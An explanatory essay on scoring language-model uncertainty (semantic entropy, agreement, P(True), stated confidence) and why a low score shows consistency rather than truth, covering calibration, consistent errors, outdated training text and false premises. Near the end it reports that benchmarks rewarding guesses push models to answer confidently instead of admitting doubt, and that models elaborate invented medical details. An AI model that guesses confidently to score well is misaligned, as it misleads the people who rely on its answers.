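# Consensus and Truth in Language Model Uncertainty: What a Low Uncertainty Score Does and Does Not Certify

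## How a language model's uncertainty is scored

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write new text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do tools that draft medical notes or search case law. These models sometimes give false answers, called hallucinations, in the same fluent prose as true ones. Developers therefore often attach an uncertainty score to an answer. Software computes this number without access to the right answer, and it should rise when the answer is less reliable. A hospital or law firm can then show the answers with low scores and send the rest to a person.

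*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues dozens of uncertainty scores. Most of those that need no extra training belong to one of three families. Some are calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, some from a comparison of its repeated answers to the same question, and some from the model's own statement of how confident it is.

### Why one question can get several answers

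A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 0.8, "Sydney" 0.19 and all other tokens a combined 0.01. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

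A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. At 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so ten runs of the question about Australia would produce "Sydney" about twice. The 0.8 for "Canberra" is a prediction about text based on patterns in the training data, and no step checks it against a factual source such as an atlas.

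### Three families of score

| Family | Score | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Sequence probability | The probability of each token in one answer | Multiply them, or average their logarithms | A probability or log-probability |
| Token probabilities | P(True) | The question and the model's own answer, with a request to judge it true or false | Read off the probability of the token for "True" | 0 to 1 |
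| Agreement | Agreement rate | Several answers to one question | Divide the count of the most common answer by the total | Up to 1 |
| Agreement | Semantic entropy | Several answers to one question | Group them by meaning and take the entropy over the groups | 0 upwards |
| Stated confidence | Stated confidence | A prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence | Read the number from the reply | Usually 0 to 100 |

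Entropy and semantic entropy increase with uncertainty, so low values are good. The other scores increase with confidence, and subtracting each from its maximum converts it into an uncertainty score.

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a fifty-token answer has a probability of 0.005. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this penalty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but concede that it has little theoretical justification. It also doesn't help when a model divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which makes each answer look improbable even though all three mean the same thing.

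P(True) avoids the problem of wording by having the model grade a finished answer. But like sequence probability, it needs the model's token probabilities, and *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the APIs of most frontier models do not supply them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message developers get when they request these probabilities from some GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

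Agreement scores can use the text of the answers alone, so they work with any model, but they require the model to answer the same question repeatedly. Stated confidence requires almost no extra computation. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, obtained it by adding a request for a number from 0 to 100 to the question. The number looks like a probability, but the model produces it in the same way as the rest of its text, and separate evidence is needed to show what it tracks.

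### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by measuring variation in meaning. The calculation has three steps.

1. **Sample.** The software puts the same question to the model several times, changing nothing except the random draws. Farquhar and colleagues took ten answers at temperature 1.
2. **Group.** Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, which means that the truth of either one would guarantee the truth of the other. The question counts as context: "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". A second language model makes these judgements. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
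3. **Take the entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a quantity is spread over a set of categories. If p is the share of each group, the semantic entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups.

In the standard version, the software calculates each group's share by adding up the token probabilities of its answers and rescaling the totals so that they sum to 1. The "discrete" version uses the fraction of answers in each group instead, so it doesn't need token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

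Suppose that ten answers to the question about Australia fall into a group of eight that mean Canberra and a group of two that mean Sydney. The discrete version gives

H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean Canberra, there is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, so is the entropy. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Some researchers divide by this maximum to put the score on a scale from 0 to 1, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) does.

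If the cities are swapped, so that eight answers mean Sydney and two mean Canberra, the entropy is still 0.50. Ten answers of Sydney score 0, as do ten answers of Canberra. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not which answer is correct. The agreement rate is also unaffected by the swap, at 0.8 in both split cases and 1 in both unanimous ones. The two scores differ only in how they treat the minority. If the two minority answers also disagreed with each other, the entropy would rise to 0.64 while the agreement rate would stay at 0.8.

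Grouping is easy to get wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998". The software put the year and the full date in different groups and marked a correct answer as uncertain. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford research group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake, in which the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. Merging different answers lowers the score. The post estimates that sampling and comparing answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

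### Discrimination and calibration

Testing an uncertainty score requires questions with known answers. Researchers grade the model's replies to these questions and compare the scores with the grades. The scores can match the grades in two quite different ways.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

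Calibration is how closely a score, read as a probability, matches the share of answers with that score that are correct. If a score is well calibrated, 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share correct. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The result is the expected calibration error, and 0 is the best possible value.

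A score can have either property without the other. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five right and five wrong. A score that gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but someone who read it as a probability would expect nearly all ten answers to be right. A score that gives 0.5 to all ten is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are right, but it can't be used to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

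The second case occurs in practice. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.809 and a calibration error of 0.076 for the stated confidence of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They then recalibrated the scores by replacing each one with the share of correct answers in its bin. This reduced the calibration error to 0.004 but also lowered the AUROC to 0.575, so someone who looked only at the calibration error would have seen only the improvement.

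Ranking matters most for selective answering, where the system shows an answer only if its uncertainty score falls below a threshold. Telling a reader that an answer is "90% likely to be correct" requires calibration. Semantic entropy is measured in nats and is not a probability, so calibration applies only after someone uses graded examples to convert it into a probability that the answer is correct.

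### The 2024 study

The Oxford group published a first version of semantic entropy at a machine-learning conference in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues published the form described above in *Nature* in June 2024, and their paper made the method widely known.

The researchers tested semantic entropy on six openly available models of the time, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions came from five collections: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Where a collection supplied passages with its questions, the researchers withheld them, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. GPT-4 graded each answer against a reference answer. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 pairs of model and collection.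 Naive entropy, which uses token probabilities and ignores meaning, averaged 0.691, and P(True) averaged 0.698. A classifier that used the model's internal state and was trained on graded answers averaged 0.687.

So the right answer had the lower entropy in about four pairs out of five. Entropy did clearly better than the alternatives, but it is still far from a reliable filter.

Longer texts need an extra stage, because biographies of the same person can mention different things without disagreeing on the facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 21 moderately well-known people and split the results into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 generated new answers to them. The entropy of those answers was the claim's score. This score also outperformed P(True) and simply asking whether the claim was likely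 to be true.

The method detects confabulations, a narrower category than hallucinations. Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random draws. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, under identical instructions. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails in a systematic way. A wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time produces the same low entropy as a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method "does not guarantee factuality". In its blog post, OATML claims only that a low score lets a user be "moderately confident" of having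 ruled out a careless error.

The paper calls its AUROC of 0.790 a lower bound because the test counted every wrong answer against the method, including consistent errors, which the method was not built to find. That is fair as a claim about detecting confabulations. But for a doctor or lawyer who wants to know whether an answer is wrong for any reason, 0.790 is the method's actual score rather than a lower bound.

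Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested uncertainty scores separately on consistent and varying errors, using four models and two question sets. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 further samples and called the error consistent if all of them meant the same thing as the original. Semantic entropy separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for separating right answers from consistent errors was between 0.36 and 0.54. Values below 0.5 are worse than guessing. They occur because consistent errors have an entropy at or near zero, while some right answers vary a little and so look less certain.

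*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities, a different family of score, might in principle fill the gap, because a model can repeat an answer every time and still assign its words a low probability. In tests by Tan and colleagues, sequence probability scored only 0.46 to 0.63 on consistent errors. P(True) did better, at 0.53 to 0.75, but it too scored well below its results on varying errors.

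### What later comparisons have found

Semantic entropy has worked reasonably well on short written answers from small models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and a newer Mistral 7B and found average AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.71. But it also found that simple statistics of answer length did about as well as the elaborate methods, and that much of the apparent success of some scores came from poor grading. When a language model replaced a word-overlap measure as the grader, the AUROC of one token-probability score on Mistral's answers to Google queries fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Semantic entropy's fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73.

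The approach also works for audio and images. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found it to be one of the most consistently strong scores for models that process audio. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that take both images and text, and found that scores of this type performed best on long, open-ended answers, where stated confidence ranked answers little better than chance.

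It did not come out ahead when Ou and colleagues compared 16 scores on direct answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions. The best overall were Deg and EigV, two scores that measure agreement from the similarity of every pair of answers, without sorting the answers into groups. Sequence probability came next. Their overall ranking is based on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and they stress that results vary with the task.

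Zhang and colleagues used much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On MMLU-Pro, the discrete version of semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.79, the agreement of ten samples 0.73 to 0.81, and stated confidence 0.79 to 0.85. Plain agreement beat semantic entropy in 22 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs they report. The test format surely explains part of this. When the answer is a single letter, there is no variation in wording for the grouping step to remove, so semantic entropy loses its main advantage. On programming tasks, where two programs seldom match closely enough to share a group, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.63. P(True), which was expected in the 2024 study to improve as models grew, scored 0.54 to 0.71 on the two models that provided the probabilities it needs.

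No family of scores is best in every case. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three scores on GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 hard science questions. The agreement rate correlated best with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. The sample is too small for any of these differences to be reliable.

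Which answers count as most uncertain also depends on the score. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on a set of science questions and listed the most uncertain tenth under each score. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) had a Jaccard similarity of 0.08, which for lists of equal length means that they shared about one question in seven. Even semantic entropy and EigV, which are both computed from repeated answers, shared fewer than one in four. If a hospital sent the most uncertain tenth of its system's answers to a human reviewer, the choice of score would, on these figures, largely determine which answers the reviewer saw.

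## What a low score states and what must be added to reach truth

All three families of score depend only on the model, the prompt, settings such as temperature, and the random draws. If the facts were different but the model stayed the same, the score would not change.

In September 2022 Kazakhstan changed the name of its capital from Nur-Sultan back to Astana. A model whose training text ended that August and which can't search the web would have been just as likely to answer "Nur-Sultan" the day after the change as the day before. Its semantic entropy would also have been the same, even though the answer had become wrong. A system that looks up documents before answering can do better, because the documents become part of the prompt and may reflect the change. But the score still depends only on the model and the documents, and the documents can be wrong.

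A low score shows that this model, with this prompt and these settings, concentrates its probability on one answer. The settings alone can lower the score. In the earlier example, a model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.19. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises "Canberra" to about 0.95. The entropy falls by more than half, although the model has no new information about Australia.

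### What more samples buy

More samples give a better estimate of the model's most likely answer and its probability. Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of a high probability than they look, because a model that gives an answer only 74% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of giving it ten times in a row. For fifty identical answers to be equally likely, the model would have to give that answer about 94% of the time.

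None of this makes the favourite answer more likely to be true. Suppose that a model answers a question rightly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60% of the time. A single sample is wrong with a probability of 0.6. For a majority of 51 samples to be wrong, at least 26 of them must be wrong, and the probability of that is

Σ C(51, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(51−k) ≈ 0.93,

where k runs from 26 to 51 and C(51, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from 51. With 11 samples the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, and with 101 samples about 98%. The extra computation makes the system more consistent and less accurate.

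Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove the general version. As samples are added, the chance that a vote picks a wrong answer shrinks exponentially if the model's most likely answer is right, and the chance that it picks the right answer shrinks exponentially if the most likely answer is wrong. They also took nine samples per problem from GPT-4.1 mini on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A wrong answer received more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems. On 6.6% of all problems, the right answer appeared in at least one sample but lost the vote. A cap of 1,024 tokens on each solution may have inflated these figures by cutting off long solutions.

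Voting over more samples can stop improving accuracy. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem by a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. The vote reached that level after about 64 attempts and barely changed afterwards. On hard science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that small models often did worse with a vote over 64 samples than with a single answer. Neither agreement among a few early samples nor token entropy identified the questions on which voting was safe well enough to prevent this.

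In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares testing one memory against another to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its contents are true. Repeated sampling is a similar check. If two copies differ, there was a printing error, and the reader learns not to trust that line. Semantic entropy catches confabulations in the same way, through differences between sampled answers. If all the copies match, the printing was sound, but the reader knows no more than before about whether the reporter got the story right.

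People who design tests and instruments make the same distinction with the terms reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Weighing yourself fifty times would not reveal the fault, but weighing an object of known weight would. The agreement rate and semantic entropy measure reliability. Li and Long make this point in statistical terms when they write that voting removes sampling variance but not systematic bias.

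### From a low score to the chance of being right

A reader who sees a low score wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. Bayes' rule gives that probability:

P(right | low) = P(low | right) × P(right) / [P(low | right) × P(right) + P(low | wrong) × P(wrong)].

P(low | right) is the share of right answers that get a low score, P(low | wrong) is the share of wrong answers that do, and P(right) is the model's overall accuracy. Suppose 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers get a low score. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers at three levels of accuracy.

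| Accuracy on these questions | Right answers with a low score | Wrong answers with a low score | Chance that a low-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| 40% | 360 | 240 | 60% |
| 10% | 90 | 360 | 20% |

Discrimination is the same in every row. If the system reports only "low" or "high" and a tie counts as half, the AUROC is always 0.75, because it compares right answers with wrong ones and ignores how many there are of each. A supplier could therefore measure the AUROC on examination questions that the model mostly gets right, and the figure would still be correct for a hospital's hardest cases. But the hospital would be wrong to expect nine in ten answers scored "low" to be right.

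Equivalently, a low score multiplies the odds of being right by 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25. Odds of 4 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 2 to 3 become 3 to 2. If wrong answers scored low as often as right ones, the multiplier would be 1 and a low score would leave the odds unchanged. If wrong answers scored low more often, a low score would be evidence against the answer.

The rule requires the accuracy and the two rates, and estimating any of them takes answers that a person or a trusted source has graded. Sampling the model again does not provide them. The rate for wrong answers deserves the most attention because every consistent error raises it. The rates for a given score can also change. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a model's reasoning mode on and off without changing its weights. A high probability for the answer's tokens predicted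 a right answer with reasoning off, but could predict a wrong one with reasoning on.

Developers can also use correct answers earlier, during training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training a model with graded answers so that its samples agree when they are correct and disagree when they are wrong. If this works, agreement becomes better evidence of truth, but only because the training used those grades.

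### The case for trusting a low score

A good objection to the argument so far is that it changes the facts while holding the model fixed, even though models depend on the facts. People write about the world, and developers train models on what they write. If Australia had chosen Sydney as its capital, the training text would be different, and so would the model. A newspaper is evidence about yesterday's events for a similar reason, though a second copy adds no further evidence. A low score can therefore support belief in an answer to the extent that the training text was accurate and the model learned it.

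One reason to expect this support is that a question with a single right answer usually has many wrong ones, so a model's errors can scatter instead of collecting on one answer. In Bay and Yearick's data, Llama 3.2 1B gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, but the vote was right on 45%, because on many other problems the wrong answers split the remaining votes. The 40–60 example above is pessimistic because it puts every error on the same answer. How much scattering helps depends on the model, however. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons across datasets and model sizes, switching on reasoning made two wrong answers more likely to match.

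The other reason comes from how models learn. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants. Developers train a base model to minimise its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that comes next. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in a set, and those meanings are right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering the 70% to 60%. Training should already have made this correction if the model can easily learn it.

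The correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. The researchers therefore expected base models that answer directly to be well calibrated. They expected calibration to break down after training that rewards preferred answers, and when a model works through a problem before answering. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, factual questions and mathematics, with 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. When 70% of such a model's samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time.

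This is the strongest evidence for reading agreement as a probability, and labels were needed only to check it. But the exceptions cover most of the systems people use. Many of the assistant versions were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, though not always by making models overconfident. When base models reasoned through school arithmetic, their most common answer was nearly always right, but they gave it less often than that accuracy would justify. Calibration is also an average over a set of questions. A model can be right on 95% of the questions where 95% of its samples agree, yet give no sign in its output of which answers are wrong.

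### Ignorance and ambiguity

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) state the case for low entropy mathematically and show which assumption it needs. They distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, when the model's probabilities don't match the truth and better training could fix them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity, when a question has several right answers that no amount of training would reduce to one. For example, "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin, while "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas.

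Let p be the model's distribution over answers, grouped by meaning, and let p* be the true distribution. The researchers use the identity

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The left side is the cross-entropy, treated here as the total uncertainty. H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution and measures ambiguity. KL(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures ignorance, since it is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the two differ more.

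If a question has exactly one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the divergence reduces to −ln p(right answer). The 80–20 split between Canberra and Sydney gives −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Reversing the split gives −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats, but leaves the semantic entropy unchanged.

Under this assumption, high entropy guarantees at least some ignorance. A model that spreads its probability widely can't have put nearly all of it on the right answer. Low entropy carries no such guarantee for a single question, because the model may have put nearly everything on a wrong answer. What Tomov and colleagues prove instead is a bound over many questions. Choose an entropy threshold δ low enough that any answer distribution below it gives its top answer a probability of at least γ. Then

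P(top answer is right | H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × P(H(p) ≤ δ)],

where L is the model's average loss, here the average of −ln p(right answer) over all the questions.

If γ is 0.95 and the top answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss on that question is at least 3.0. A model with a small average loss L can't make that mistake often. If 80% of questions fall below the entropy threshold, an average loss of 0.3 guarantees that at least 87% of the low-entropy answers are right. With an average loss of 1.5 the guarantee drops to 37%, and from about 2.4 upwards it disappears. Nobody can calculate L without knowing the right answers, so the theorem doesn't establish truth from entropy alone. It also requires the average loss, just as Bayes' rule requires the accuracy.

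Both halves of the result fail when a question has several correct answers. A model that has learned every suitable diabetes drug, and how often each is appropriate, should spread its answers across them, so high entropy may reflect what it has learned. Even a perfect model's average loss then equals the entropy of the true distribution, so the loss can no longer be small enough to rule out confident mistakes.

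The researchers also prove that no formula applied to p can measure ignorance in general. For any p over K answers, the truth might be identical to p, in which case the model's ignorance is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, in which case the divergence is at least ln K. The score is the same in both cases. Because the second case has only one right answer, restricting a system to such questions can't settle whether a particular low-scoring answer is right, though it does restore the guarantee about averages.

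To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known true answer distributions. They took two existing sets of questions with several accepted answers and counted the Wikipedia passages supporting each answer. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which they converted to probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. The researchers then compared pairs of answer distributions and measured how often an uncertainty score was higher for the one further from the true distribution. The result is interpreted like AUROC.

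On trivia with one right answer, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 (0.5 is chance) across six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It fell to between 0.57 and 0.67 on AmbigQA* and between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA*. Scores based on internal states or on several models also did poorly there. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion one, semantic entropy improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on trivia but worsened from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*.

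The experiment measures how well a score detects a mismatch between a model's answers and a "true" distribution based on mentions in Wikipedia. A model that always answered "heat" would be right every time, but its divergence would still be large, about 1.9 nats, because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. The results therefore don't mean that low-scoring answers to ambiguous questions are wrong half the time, and a user who needs any one correct answer can accept some mismatch. The practical danger is that if a model names metformin ten times out of ten, a doctor may take the low score as a sign that there is no real alternative, when the model has only left the alternatives out.

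### When a score carries little information

Ambiguity is not the only way for a score to lose its connection with correctness. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the term "proxy failure" for any case in which a score computed from a model's behaviour stops tracking whether its answers are right. They tie it to mutual information, written I(C, S), which measures how much someone learns about correctness C from seeing the score S. It is zero if the two are independent. If p is the share of answers that are right, then

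|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I(C, S) / [2p(1 − p)] ).

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a score that carries 0.005 nats of information about correctness must have an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6. This limit loosens as the information increases, and at 0.125 nats or more it allows any AUROC from 0 to 1. The limit can therefore be used to show that a score is useless, but not that it is good.

A second proposition shows that entropy calculated from token probabilities can be useless in this way. A model might choose between a right and a wrong answer at one key word and then continue with routine phrasing. The two answers can have nearly identical patterns of token probabilities, so the entropy contains almost no information about which one is right. For any limit above zero on that information, the proof constructs a case that stays within it. The proof shows that this failure is possible,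 but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

In the experiments, with models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, the same score often worked in one setting and failed in another. The probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.87 on Ministral 3 8B's answers to questions about rarely mentioned people and things, but only 0.33 on Qwen 3 4B's answers to the same questions. Semantic entropy scored between 0.41 and 0.55 on trivia for three of the models, far below its average of 0.790 in the 2024 study. A gap that wide suggests the choice of model and the details of sampling and grouping can matter as much as the formula.

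Srey and colleagues also trained a small program on graded answers to convert each score into a probability of being right. For Gemma 2 9B, one score based on the model's internal state had an AUROC of only 0.18 on the questions about rarely mentioned things, much worse than guessing. Conversion raised it to 0.82. The score had carried information in reverse, and graded answers were needed to discover that. On the same model's answers to science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 both before and after conversion, because a conversion can't add information that the score doesn't contain.

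## Why a model repeats the same wrong answer

Ignorance alone does not make a model repeat the same wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A model with no information about a birthday has no reason to favour any of the 365 dates. Ten dates drawn at random are all different 88% of the time, so semantic entropy would be near its maximum and the reader would have a warning that the answer may be wrong.

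For a model to give the same wrong answer ten times, something has to bias every sample toward that answer. Errors on rare facts are common, but they are mostly confabulations, which vary from sample to sample, so agreement scores can catch them. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

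### Errors and outdated facts in the training text

A mistake repeated in the training text can become a base model's most probable answer. The text also contains outdated information and stops at a fixed cutoff date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out.

Suppose a treatment recommendation changed shortly before a model's training cutoff, and 19 of every 20 training passages on the subject still give the old one. If the model learned these proportions perfectly, it would name the outdated treatment with a probability of 0.95. The chance that ten samples would all name it is 60% at temperature 1 and 97% at temperature 0.5.

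Even rare errors in the training text can affect a model's answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues trained a model on data that was 0.001% medical misinformation. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

Repeating a question in the same words won't expose an error that dominates the training text. Rewording it might, if the text also contains the correction and the new wording resembles the passages where the correction appears. If the fact changed after the training cutoff, as in the example of Kazakhstan's capital, no rewording can expose the error. Later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to Kalai and colleagues, but it does little to fix an obscure dosage error that nobody thought to correct.

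### Shortcuts that fail on unusual cases

A model can also learn a rule that works for most text but fails on the exceptions. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word using only the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model could use only "out of", so it couldn't distinguish the sentence from one that began with "He". A model that always wrote "his mind" would give that answer the same probability when it was wrong, because the sentence was about a woman, as when it was right.

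Current models still repeat some errors, even though they use far more context. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3, when the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. If the ten answers were split evenly between 2 and 3, their semantic entropy would be 0.69 nats, well below the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples, even though every answer was wrong. A model that tends to choose the option in a particular position in a list would also give consistent answers, whether or not they were correct.

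A different method would have exposed the mistake, but more samples of the same kind would not. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter before answering and counted correctly.

### A faulty input that every sample inherits

If the prompt contains an error, every sample starts from it.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a test in which researchers put invented syndromes and laboratory tests into clinical scenarios and asked six models to interpret them. According to Medical Economics (2025), the models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases. GPT-4o did best, at 53%, and a one-line caution in the prompt reduced its rate to 23%. The study didn't measure how often one model would repeat the false detail for the same scenario. But at rates this high, agreement between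 samples can't be good evidence that a syndrome exists.

A wrong document has the same effect as a false premise. If a hospital's system retrieves an old dosing table, the prompt for all ten samples contains the wrong dose. The more closely the model follows its documents, the lower the entropy. Rephrasing the question doesn't help while the document stays in the prompt. To expose the error, the system has to remove the document, retrieve a different one, or check the premise separately before asking for an answer.

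### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Under this scoring a guess can gain a point but can't lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores.

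Scoring that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one also favours repeating the same guess. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports three answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that draws its answers in those proportions scores 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 0.35 points, on average. A model that always gives the first answer averages 0.4, the highest possible. Its answers have zero entropy, but it is wrong on 60% of such questions. If wrong answers lost a point, this strategy would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and declining to answer, for a score of zero, would be better.

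Real models have not reached that optimum, because many of their guesses still vary. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to four models. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system withheld the answer if the model judged them inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the paper's accuracy figures and its scores with a one-point penalty for errors.

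| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. That model had already declined about a third of the questions, compared with 1% to 7% for the others, so it had probably withheld many of the guesses that would have varied. If so, a model that declines more questions makes fewer errors, but a larger share of its remaining errors will pass an agreement check. Comparing two answers is a weak test, though, and more samples would have caught some of the remaining errors.

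The check also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so a model can adjust how readily it guesses. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than declining every question.

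### Training that concentrates probability

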